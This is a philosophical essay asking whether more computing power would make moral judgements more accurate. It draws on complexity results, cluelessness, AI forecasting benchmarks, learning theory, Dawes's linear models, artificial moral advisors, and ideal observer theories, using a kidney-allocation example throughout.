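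How hard it is to calculate the best plan depends partly on whether future welfare should be discounted, a question of values on which philosophers and economists disagree. Suppose a planner discounts future benefits by 5% a year. Everything more than 100 years away then makes up at most 0.6% of the total she could achieve, so she can ignore it and still find a nearly optimal plan, although the calculation may take very long. Someone who thinks that a death in 200 years matters as much as a death today cannot take this shortcut.

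### Rules and virtues

Deontologists judge acts by whether they comply with duties or rules. Checking a rule seems easier for a computer than predicting the future, though this depends on what the rule requires the computer to work out. Stenseke cites supporting work by Lindner and colleagues, who found that the time needed to check a plan against a set of duties grows only in proportion to the plan's length, whereas checking it by utilitarian standards is intractable. However, *On the computational complexity of action evaluations*, an earlier analysis, put consequentialism and deontology in equivalent complexity classes.

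One version of the golden rule permits an action only if it is acceptable to everyone affected. Stenseke calculates that applying it to two actions, with five preferences per person and 8 billion people, takes 80 billion checks. If each check took one operation, a machine running at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, Carlsmith's rough figure for the human brain, could finish in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. But it would first need data on everyone's preferences and on how each action would affect them, which more speed would not provide.

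Some rules are also hard to calculate. A moral philosopher might look for the rules that would benefit people most if everybody followed them, and that nobody would gain by breaking. In game theory, strategies form a Nash equilibrium if nobody can gain by changing only their own. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total benefit is NP-hard, and so is getting reliably close to it. Arrangements in which people respond to a shared signal, as drivers do at traffic lights, are easier to find. A computer can find one in polynomial time, but finding the best one is often NP-hard too.

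Virtue ethicists care about character and practical wisdom, which people acquire through experience. Stenseke treats this as a learning problem. A trained system may respond to a new case almost instantly, but then the difficulty lies in the training. The system needs enough labelled cases, and it also needs assumptions about how old cases resemble new ones. Suppose a learner has to predict whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy. There are eight possible sequences, and if all are equally likely, every learning method is wrong half the time on average. A method can do better only if the weather has patterns and the method is suited to them.

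Weather forecasters soon learn from experience which assumptions work, but in ethics somebody has to decide what counts as a correct response before a machine can learn to give it. Stenseke therefore doubts that existing systems for moral learning can produce new moral insight. He also admits that deep learning works much better in practice than the theory explains, so theoretical limits on learning may be a poor guide to what such systems will be able to do.

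He concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This is convincing if a perfect machine must find the best action in every possible case within a realistic time. But his results take values as given, such as the weight on waiting time. In the consequentialist problems, a function supplies the moral value of each outcome.

### Good answers instead of perfect ones

Bostrom's claim requires only that a machine judge better than people do. Nobody has compared a billion policy packages before choosing one. If human brains are computers of some kind, the same limits apply to them.

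An NP-hard problem can also have many easy cases. When a person wants to give a kidney to a relative but is not compatible, two or more such pairs can swap donors. Finding the best set of swaps is NP-hard when there is a limit on how many pairs each swap can involve. David Abraham, Avrim Blum and Tuomas Sandholm proved this in 2007, and in the same paper they presented an algorithm that solved the problem exactly on a nationwide scale. An American exchange programme adopted it. Realistic pools of patients evidently lack the features that make the worst cases hard.

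When exact answers are infeasible to compute, approximate ones may be good enough. Stenseke mostly sets them aside, because somebody would have to decide how close is close enough, and a guarantee of reaching half the best possible value may not be very reassuring. Some problems are hard even to approximate. He describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, in which any child left alone may get up to mischief. In the general version of this problem, it is intractable even to tell whether the best achievable reward is above zero. This is again a worst-case result, and real kindergartens handle the problem in practice.

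More searching usually leads to better answers, but with diminishing returns. Suppose the values of the transplant service's packages follow a normal distribution, and a committee evaluates 100 packages picked at random. On average, the best of these will be about 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical package. A machine that evaluates 100 million will, on average, find one about 5.7 standard deviations better. It does a million times as much work for a little more than twice the improvement. The extra improvement could still save many lives, and a good search method would do better than picking at random.

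### Forecasts that run out

All these calculations need forecasts, and some forecasts deteriorate quickly. Suppose a health service is predicting the spread of a new infection, and the error in its forecast doubles every year. If its estimate of current infections is 1% off, the error reaches 64% after six years, at which point the forecast is useless. If the original estimate were a thousand times better, the forecast would last about 16 years, because a thousand is roughly 2<sup>10</sup>.

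A faster computer can run a more detailed model and get more out of the tests the service has already done, but it could not provide the better estimate because it cannot tell whether untested people are infected. More tests are also expensive. Random sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, so making it 10 times smaller takes about 100 times as many tests. The smaller error would extend the forecast by just over three years.

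The meteorologist Edward Lorenz made this kind of error growth famous with his remark that a butterfly flapping its wings could lead to a tornado weeks later. In many useful forecasts, errors don't grow this way. Predicting the year a particular transplant patient will die is very hard, but predicting the average survival of 10,000 patients is much easier, because errors in the individual predictions largely cancel out. The forecasts a transplant service needs for its scoring rule are mostly averages of this kind, unlike forecasts of how a policy will affect society in a century.

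### Effects that nobody can foresee

James Lenman turned this difficulty into an objection to consequentialism in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Acts that affect who lives and who is born have consequences through all later generations, and people can foresee only a tiny part of them. Lenman argues that if an act is right only when its total consequences are best, people have almost no idea which acts are right.

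Consequentialists often reply that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Let *d* be the foreseeable advantage of one act over another and *X* the unforeseeable difference between them, so the total difference is *d* + *X*. If there is no more reason to expect *X* to be positive than negative, its expected value is zero, and people should base their choice on *d*. Lenman doubts that ignorance justifies treating the possibilities as equally likely, since the answer can depend on how one divides them up.

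Hilary Greaves defends the reply for some cases in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping someone across the road may change when people meet, and therefore which children are born. But for every story in which helping leads to a disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. She calls this simple cluelessness. The choice between the two kidney patients seems similar. Either might have a descendant who does something terrible, and the hospital has no reason to suspect one family more than the other.

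The effects cancel only in expectation, though, so the hospital's choice might still be the one that leads to a catastrophe. If an accurate judgement must identify the act with the best actual consequences, nobody can do much better than a coin toss here, and a faster machine probably can't either. If it only has to identify the act with the best expected consequences, the hospital can do quite well with a good survival model.

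In other cases, there are specific reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones, a situation Greaves calls complex cluelessness. Her example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they may also affect population size and much that depends on it, and there are serious arguments both that these later effects are good and that they are bad.

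Suppose, for example, that a programme saves 1,000 lives, and the arguments about its later effects support anything from a loss equivalent to 5,000 lives to a gain equivalent to 5,000. The total effect is then between a loss equivalent to 4,000 lives and a gain equivalent to 6,000. Nothing justifies picking the midpoint, because the arguments for a loss and for a gain are not symmetrical. Greaves suggests that in such cases the evidence may not support any precise probability.

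A more powerful computer could find mistakes in these arguments and so narrow the range. It might discover that one argument misreads the data on how birth rates respond when fewer children die. But we would have to wait centuries for data on effects that take centuries to appear. Part of the disagreement is also about whether a larger population is good, which is an evaluative question that no data will settle.

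### How machine forecasters compare with people

Researchers can test directly, over a few months, whether machines forecast better than people. They usually compare the machines with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

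Expert human forecasters still outperformed AI in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best language model a score of 0.101 on its ForecastBench test, against 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower scores are better. It projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters also beat bots in contests run by the forecasting platform Metaculus in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, though the result in one quarter could have been due to chance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professionals were still ahead and projected that AI systems could pass them by mid-2027.

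The gap then closed faster than Metaculus had projected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. AI systems also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

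Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with human forecasts collected once, in 2024, and relies on statistical adjustments to make the two comparable. This seems a fair point about ForecastBench, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus Cup, where people and machines competed at the same time. However, in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares such tournaments to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head contests.

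Another difficulty is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for some questions, and a forecaster can do well by copying it. *The copier line* (Dominus, August 2026) compared the scores of 527 entrants with that price and found that none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat it. On these questions, parity between the best people and the best machines may therefore mean only that both are about as good as the market.

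Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) goes further, claiming that two years of scaling had not increased the information models add to the market price. If this is right, more computing power has made models better at reaching the market's estimates without giving them knowledge that the market lacks. But the paper is an unreviewed preprint that predates the summer's results, and the reported profits of some AI forecasters on prediction markets suggest otherwise.

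The machines' advantage seems to come largely from how much they can read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take its author a week. One system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia. The author thinks AI systems generally have worse judgement than people but need it less, because they can look up how often similar things have happened instead of guessing. So computing power improves these forecasts, mainly by getting more out of existing information. The best systems also have better methods and data. Some combine models from several companies, and one company buys datasets that other models cannot easily access.

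Most of the evidence concerns the near future. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. AI systems also answer longer-range questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one spends five minutes on whether respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040 and gives a 7% chance. Its reasons are sensible, but nobody can score the forecast until 2040.

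Ethical decisions also need conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen under each option. A government considering whether to pay kidney donors wants to know how many people would die on the waiting list with and without payment. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts told its author that models had probably improved since but were still behind the best superforecasters.

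Even an accurate conditional forecast might mislead the government. Suppose a model correctly predicts that countries that start paying donors will have shorter waiting lists ten years later. Those countries might also be the ones that spend most on preventing kidney disease, and their lists would have shortened anyway. To find out what the payments themselves do, someone would have to try them in some regions and not in others, and wait for the results.

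## Does weighing more variables make a judgement more accurate?

AI forecasters do well largely because they can read so much, but they can also test which variables are worth using. A forecaster keeps blood pressure in a survival model if it improves the predictions and drops it if it doesn't. A hospital has no comparable test for which facts should decide who gets a kidney. Whether a fact about a patient counts, and in which direction, is an evaluative premise, as is the weight given to waiting time.

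The hospital choosing between patients A and B could lengthen its list of variables. It could add age, because some people think a 25-year-old has a stronger claim than a 60-year-old who would gain the same number of years, though others call that discrimination. It could add desert, and give lower priority to a patient who ruined his kidneys by ignoring medical advice. It could add past promises, if a surgeon told B that the next suitable kidney would be his. If it could use a pig's kidney instead, it would have to decide whether the pig's death counts, and so whether species matters. A computer could easily store all these variables, but someone who thinks desert has no place in medicine would say the longer list had made the hospital's judgements worse.

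Adding a variable can make a forecast more accurate but lead to a worse decision. Suppose that richer patients live longer after a kidney transplant because they can pay for better care. A model that includes income will predict years gained more accurately, but a hospital that allocates kidneys by those predictions will give more of them to the rich. The hospital might reasonably leave income out and accept less accurate predictions.

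Leaving a fact out of a judgement amounts to giving it a weight of zero. A judge who knew the right weight for every variable would never become less accurate by considering more of them, because she could ignore any that didn't matter. But real judges don't know the right weights, so each variable they add brings another weight they may get wrong.

### When the same fact counts for and against

The kidney score gives a patient a point for every year of waiting, whatever else is true of him. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy thinks that reasons don't generally work this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes his view, *holism about reasons*, which is that a fact that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. For example, a remark's being funny is often a reason to make it, and a stronger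 one if the mood is too gloomy. But if the remark is also offensive, its being funny may be no reason at all, rather than a reason that the offence outweighs.

The surgeon's promise to B could work in the same way. Normally it would count in B's favour. If B obtained it by lying about his health, it may count for nothing, and if B paid for it, it may count against him.

The opposite view, atomism, is that a reason always counts in the same direction. The simplest atomist rule for 20 yes-or-no features needs 20 weights. If holism is true, whether the promise helps B could depend on which of the other 19 features are present. Those features can combine in 2<sup>19</sup>, or 524,288, ways, so a hospital might have to answer that many questions about the promise alone. Each extra feature doubles the number.

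Holism doesn't imply that things are this bad. Dancy claims that any reason could behave differently in some possible case, but some reasons may never do so. His opponents, the generalists, add that the exceptions may follow rules. Kant arguably thought that someone's happiness counts in favour of an act only when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law, so one condition determines whether happiness counts in each case. In the hospital, a rule that promises count unless the patient got them dishonestly might replace most of the half-million answers. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". Generalists answer that this depends on what moral properties are, which holism doesn't settle.

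Both sides typically accept that two cases cannot differ morally without also differing in some other way. So unless error theory is true, a complete table of verdicts for every possible combination of facts must exist. They also agree that such a table would not be a moral principle, because it would explain nothing. A computer might still be able to use the table if it could find out what the entries are.

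### How many correct answers a learner needs

Machine learning could fill in the table without anyone writing out every entry. A learning algorithm takes some cases with the correct verdicts and looks for a rule that fits them. Gogate's *Computational Learning Theory* gives a standard result on how many cases are enough.

Let each case be a list of *n* yes-or-no features with a yes-or-no label, such as whether the patient should have priority. Let *H* be the set of rules that the learner considers, and |*H*| the number of rules in it. The learner sees *m* random cases and picks any rule in *H* that fits every label. The aim is a rule that gets at most a fraction *ε* of new cases wrong, and *δ* is the acceptable risk of ending up with a worse one. The learner has enough cases if

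*m* ≥ (ln |*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

where ln is the natural logarithm. To see why, call a rule bad if it gets more than *ε* of all cases wrong. A bad rule fits one random case with a probability below 1 − *ε*. It fits all *m* cases with a probability below (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>, which is at most *e*<sup>−*εm*</sup>. There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the labels is at most |*H*|*e*<sup>−*εm*</sup>. Requiring this to be no more than *δ* and solving for *m* gives the formula.

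In the table, *ε* and *δ* are both 0.05, so the learner should have a 95% chance of getting at most 5% of new cases wrong.

| Rules allowed | Features | Number of rules | Labelled cases that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 10 | 2<sup>1,024</sup> | 14,256 |
| Any rule | 20 | 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> | 14,536,410 |
| Simple conjunctions | 10 | 59,049 | 280 |
| Simple conjunctions | 20 | about 3.5 billion | 500 |

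Ten yes-or-no features distinguish 1,024 kinds of patient, and an unrestricted rule can treat each kind differently. A conjunction is a much simpler rule, such as one that gives priority to patients who are under 18, have waited more than five years and do not have diabetes. It requires, rules out or ignores each feature, so *n* features allow only 3<sup>*n*</sup> conjunctions.

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Gogate warns that the formula greatly overestimates what learners need in practice. A hospital that could choose its cases would need just one correct label for each kind of patient, which is 1,024 labels for 10 features and about a million for 20. In *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved a minimum for a learner that sees random cases and has to be ready for any rule. With 20 features, no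 such learner can guarantee an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence from fewer than about 655,000 labels. A faster machine can search for a rule that fits the labels it has, but the minimum applies even with infinite computing power.

A learner needs few labels to learn a conjunction because it assumes in advance that the correct rule is one. A conjunction cannot give priority to patients who are under 18 *or* have waited five years, and it cannot let a promise count for one patient and against another. If the correct rule does either, a learner restricted to conjunctions will misjudge some patients however many labels it is given. The assumption about the rule's form is an evaluative premise, and the learner has to rely on it more as the number of features grows.

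People seem to learn to make moral judgements without seeing a million labelled cases. The generalists Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people can do this only if morality has enough of a pattern, with a finite number of reasons and a finite number of conditions that modify those reasons in regular ways. Critics reply that people acquire knowledge in other areas without principles that describe such a pattern, and that McKeever and Ridge overestimate how reliable even wise people are in new situations. If McKeever and Ridge are right, a machine that looked for the right kind of pattern might also need far fewer labelled cases.

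It would still need correct labels, and for a rule about priority these have to come from people, who disagree. A learner trained on the verdicts of either doctor, the one who sets *w* at 0.5 or the one who sets it at 2, will learn to reproduce that doctor's verdicts and could pass the 95% test against them. If the hospital mixes the two sets, some cases will carry both labels and no rule will fit them all. A version of the formula for this situation requires about ten times as many cases at these settings. Even then, it guarantees only that the rule will match new labels almost as often as it matched the old ones.

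If the hospital trained only on cases where the two doctors agree, it could not learn which value of *w* from 0.5 to 2 is right, however many cases it collected. The difference between two patients' scores changes in a straight line as *w* changes, so if the same patient ranks first at both 0.5 and 2, that patient also ranks first at every value in between. Every *w* in that range therefore fits every agreed case.

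### Adding up a few numbers

When judgements can be checked against an outcome, people are surprisingly bad at combining even a few variables. The psychologist Robyn Dawes compared human judges with very crude formulas in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The crudest useful formula measures each variable in standard deviations from its average, flips signs where needed so that higher values predict a higher outcome, and adds the variables with equal weights. Dawes also tried random weights, keeping only the direction of each variable. The table gives correlations with the actual outcome, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is useless.

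| What they predicted | Average human judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to data, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, from 11 test scores | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, from 10 variables (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of students, from 3 variables | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

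The 0.19 for the admissions committee comes from only 23 students, but the pattern holds in every row. Dawes says this is because people are good at choosing variables and knowing whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome, but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had coded did.

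More variables did not always help either. Loan officers saw five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and judged which would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified about 74% of the firms correctly. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities would have classified about 80% correctly.

So a machine can beat experts with a sum simple enough for a pocket calculator. Fitted weights can do better still, but only with enough data. Dawes puts the requirement at 15 to 20 cases per variable, so the model needs more known outcomes with each variable added.

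Every number in the table depends on a known outcome, such as the students' grades or the patients' diagnoses. Dawes recommends equal weights even where nobody can measure the outcome, provided that people know which variables matter and in which direction. In contested ethical judgements, people often disagree about this.

Equal weights are also less neutral than they sound, because their effect depends on how the variables are scaled. Suppose that among patients on the list, the standard deviation is 6 for years gained and 2 for years waited. On Dawes's common scale, one year of waiting then counts as much as three years of life, so *w* is 3 and the kidney goes to B. If the hospital adds the raw years instead, *w* is 1 and the kidney goes to A.

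In the studies, the choice of weights made little difference. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the scores *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.8, so they rank people in much the same way. This no longer holds when the variables are strongly negatively correlated. If the patients who would gain most had usually waited least, and the correlation between gain and waiting time was −0.8, the two scores would be uncorrelated. Ethical disputes are usually about choices like this, in which each option is better in one way and worse in another.

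Dawes describes a dispute over values in which equal weights helped. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they said were better at stopping an attacker from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that these bullets caused far worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, found that policymakers cared about stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted all three equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping attackers and less likely to injure people than the one in use, and the city council accepted it.

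The new bullet was better than the old one by everybody's standards, so it was easy to accept whatever the weights, but no decision about the kidney is better for both patients. The Denver rule also had a hidden bias. It gave three factors equal weight, but the ratings for injury and for risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so harm counted about twice as much as stopping power. A longer list can easily introduce this kind of bias. If a hospital added years on dialysis to a score that already included years waited, it might come close to doubling *w* for many patients without anyone deciding that waiting matters more.

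### An adviser that keeps its user's values

One response is to let people choose the values and leave the rest to the machine. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose software that does this. They model it on Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is perfectly impartial. A working adviser cannot gather every fact, so it uses the user's own principles to pick out the relevant ones.

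Someone who cares about animals might ask the software adviser to suggest a restaurant. It would look up how each restaurant's suppliers treat their animals and rank the options. For someone who cares more about workers, it would look up wages instead. Many people can't state their principles, so the software could ask what they think about various cases and work out rules from the answers.

Giubilini and Savulescu argue that people often fall short of their own standards because they lack time or information, or their emotions mislead them. A shopper who wants free-range eggs, for example, may choose a box because of the picture on it. Governments imposed military quarantines during outbreaks of plague in the 1990s but not for HIV or tuberculosis, which killed more people. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that this was because sudden outbreaks attract more attention. A machine that checked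 such decisions against the principles behind them could improve many, and more computing power would let it check more.

The adviser's accuracy is conditional, because it always tells you what you ought to do given your principles. It would give the doctors at 0.5 and 2 opposite advice about the kidney without making a mistake in either case. For a Humean constructivist, this is close to all the accuracy there is. A realist will think that at least one of the doctors has reached the wrong answer, even though the advice followed correctly from that doctor's principles.

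One worry is that the adviser would work just as well for a psychopath. Giubilini and Savulescu would have a panel of moral experts build in filters so that it never recommended, for example, killing or stealing. They admit that this would make it unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing is justified, but they think it would still be useful for most everyday decisions. This is reasonable for choosing restaurants, but it helps less with contested questions such as assisted dying, where people disagree about whether the filter should apply. The panel would have to settle that before the machine did any calculation.

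Users may also refuse advice that they find absurd. A utilitarian who asks how to do the most good might be told to give away most of her income. Giubilini and Savulescu see this as an advantage, because the clash could prompt her to rethink her principles or her reaction. She might decide to give a third of her income instead of most of it, or she might give up utilitarianism. Either change could be an improvement, but the adviser can't tell her which one is. If she drops whichever principle is hardest for her to follow, she may end up with advice that suits her better but is no more accurate.

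Others object that moral judgement needs emotion. Giubilini and Savulescu reply that emotions mostly serve as shortcuts. Disgust, for instance, can alert people to a possible wrong before they have thought about it, but it also leads some people to condemn homosexuality. Giubilini and Savulescu think software could do what is useful in these shortcuts more reliably, by calculating instead of guessing and by pointing out the morally relevant features of a situation. They concede that it could not replace the feelings that lead people to endorse advice and act on it. Another difficulty is that the adviser judges relevance by the user's own standards. If a doctor has never considered that a promise might matter, an adviser that applied only her existing principles would not mention the promise to B. Giubilini and Savulescu partly answer this by suggesting that the software could also offer criteria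 for the user to consider.

Holism raises a similar problem. An adviser that has inferred from a user's past answers that she values keeping promises may apply that value to a promise obtained by bribery. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports a related criticism, that such systems assume stable principles although people's values depend on context and change with experience. Some scholars conclude that an adviser should help users examine a dilemma and challenge their assumptions instead of giving them a verdict. Such an adviser could ask the doctor how B obtained his promise, but she would have to decide what difference the answer makes.

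## Would fully informed and perfectly rational judges agree?

The verdicts of Giubilini and Savulescu's software depend on its user's values, but other philosophers have tried to define a judge who would give the same verdict whoever asked. If every such judge would choose the same *w*, there would be a strong reason to consider that value the accurate one, and a powerful machine might be able to work it out.

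### The ideal observer

Roderick Firth gave the best-known definition in 1952. According to Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Firth held that calling an act right means saying that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, such as with approval. The table lists the traits Firth gave this observer.

| Trait | Meaning | What more computing power could do |
|---|---|---|
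| Omniscience | Knows every non-ethical fact | Draw more conclusions from existing data |
| Omnipercipience | Imagines all the facts and possible outcomes as vividly as if perceiving them | Simulate outcomes in more detail, though perhaps not how they feel |
| Disinterestedness | Has no special interest in particular people, such as its own child | Detect favouritism, but not remove its source |
| Dispassionateness | Feels no emotions, such as jealousy, towards particular people | Detect their influence, but not remove their source |
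| Consistency | Always reacts in the same way to the same act | Supply most of it |
| Normality | Is otherwise like an ordinary human being | Nothing |

The observer knows only non-ethical facts because the definition would be circular if it also had to know what was right.

A computer can test for favouritism by swapping two patients' names and checking whether the verdict changes. But if someone has built it to favour the hospital's donors, more computing power will help it favour them more efficiently. Normality is more important than its place at the end of the list suggests, because an observer without ordinary human sympathies could know exactly how much a patient was suffering and not care.

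Firth wrote that any plausible description of an ideal observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that people could not know how such a being would react, or see why its verdicts should bind them. He prefers the impartial spectator of the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith, an imagined bystander who is well informed and has no stake in the matter. In Ben-Moshe's version, people first correct for misinformation and self-interest while keeping their society's standards. At this stage, a slaveholder might consider only the interests of other slaveholders. People then extend this impartiality to everyone affected, which rules out slavery. This second step is a great moral improvement that requires very little computation.

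Smith allowed for some local variation. He thought the same degree of thrift could look miserly in a Polish nobleman and extravagant in a citizen of Amsterdam. If *w* is like thrift, impartial spectators from two countries might set it differently.

This would be awkward for Firth, because his definition refers to *any* ideal observer. If one would give the kidney to A and another would give it to B, neither choice is right on his theory. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory as an account of how people can genuinely disagree. The two doctors contradict each other if both are claiming to know how every ideal observer would react, but both claims could be false. Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe cites, considers the possibility that ideal observers would agree on only some issues. Only those issues would then have correct answers.

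### Better-informed versions of real people

Other philosophers start with a real person and ask what she would want if she knew more. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly confronts all the relevant information available at the time. Brandt included any conclusion the public evidence supports, even if nobody has drawn it yet, so a fast machine could help a great deal. But he accepted that a desire might be so deeply ingrained that no information would shift it, and that it would still count as rational.

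In Peter Railton's 1986 account, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

Knowing what is good for each person does not settle who should get a kidney, since A and B would presumably both want it if they were fully informed. Railton therefore defines moral rightness by what people would approve of if they were fully informed and counted everyone's interests equally. Counting interests equally is a value judgement, and it leaves open whether a long wait strengthens a patient's claim or only the size of the benefit matters.

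Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that saying someone has a reason to do something means that all fully rational agents would want it done in her circumstances. In his account, fully rational agents have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and they revise their desires until they form a coherent whole. Smith expected their desires to converge, whatever they wanted at first. He accepted that if they would not converge, there are no such reasons.

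In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the idea into a proposal that a powerful AI should aim at *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together". Of these conditions, only thinking faster is purely a matter of computing power. Growing up together would probably make people agree more, but children who grow up together often also share mistakes.

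Yudkowsky did not assume that everyone's wishes would coincide. The AI would act on them only where they cohered, and would need more agreement before steering the world towards a narrower outcome. If half of humanity ended up at a *w* of 0.5 and half at 2, the AI might leave the matter to people. That may be a sensible way to design a machine, but the hospital still wouldn't know who should get the kidney.

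### Brandt's doubt about agreement

Brandt raised the main objection to Firth in 1955. How a person reacts to the facts depends partly on her upbringing, so two people could have every trait on Firth's list and still react differently.

Brandt found an example in his research among the Hopi. Children sometimes kept birds on strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and adults did not object. Brandt found no factual belief that would explain this, such as a belief that birds feel little pain. A defender of Firth could reply that knowing a bird is in pain is different from imagining the pain vividly, and that the adults might have objected if they had been omnipercipient. Nobody can test this, so both sides are extrapolating from people who fall far short of the ideal.

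Smith extrapolated from the agreement that moral argument has already produced, for instance over slavery. He also thought many stubborn disagreements persist because somebody is relying on authority instead of thinking the question through. But people can come to agree for reasons other than argument. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of polygamy in the Mormon Church. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the Church's president announced a divine revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their disapproval may be sincere, and a survey today would not reveal that it began with pressure instead of argument.

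### Can one mind compare every life?

David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the mid-1990s that a fully informed judge might not be possible. To say which life would be best for someone, the judge has to know what each possible life is like, and someone who has never had a child or lost her faith may not be able to learn what that is like from a book.

Sobel considers a judge who compares possible lives by living them one after another. Memories of earlier lives would change the later ones. Someone who remembers a hundred careers cannot find out what it is like to be a nun who has never wanted anything else. The judge could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but she would then need a standpoint from which to rank the lives, since the nun's life and a gambler's may each have looked best while she was living it. Sobel also suggests that an idealised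 self might regard the actual person's limited life with horror and think that person better off dead.

Rosati worries that so much information would change the judge's character as well as her knowledge. If the judge ends up with little in common with the original person, it isn't clear why that person should accept her verdict. Some of the changes don't look like improvements. Allan Gibbard pointed out that someone who always vividly pictured other people's innards might no longer want to have dinner with them.

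A faster machine could simulate more lives, but if Sobel is right, it would still have no neutral standpoint from which to rank them. The objection is weaker when a decision involves comparing only a few kinds of life. Many transplant patients have also lived on dialysis and can say which was better. Their memories are imperfect, and some will have changed since then, but a hospital could learn a lot by asking them.

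### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Even if a judge could be fully informed, that may not guarantee agreement with other judges. In an example Street takes from Gibbard, Caligula tortures his victims precisely because he knows exactly how they feel.

The theories deal with Caligula differently. Firth excludes him by requiring the observer to be normal. Railton can allow that torture is good for Caligula but say that it is wrong because his victims' interests count equally. Smith has to say that Caligula is irrational, since otherwise rational agents would not all converge. Kantians agree with Smith that Caligula is making a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think that reasons to be moral do not come from people's interests or desires. Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity and, for the same reason, everyone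 else's. If this argument is sound, a good enough reasoner could show Caligula his error. Street thinks it fails, and philosophers still disagree about it after decades of careful criticism.

Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain as other people do, except when it will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, but Street defended the man in 2009. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes her point that his earlier and later selves are in effect at war if his indifference ends at midnight, when Tuesday begins, and he then regrets the operation he has scheduled. He could notice this conflict by thinking ahead. If he remained indifferent throughout Tuesday, it would be much harder to find any conflict in his outlook or to be sure that he was making a mistake.

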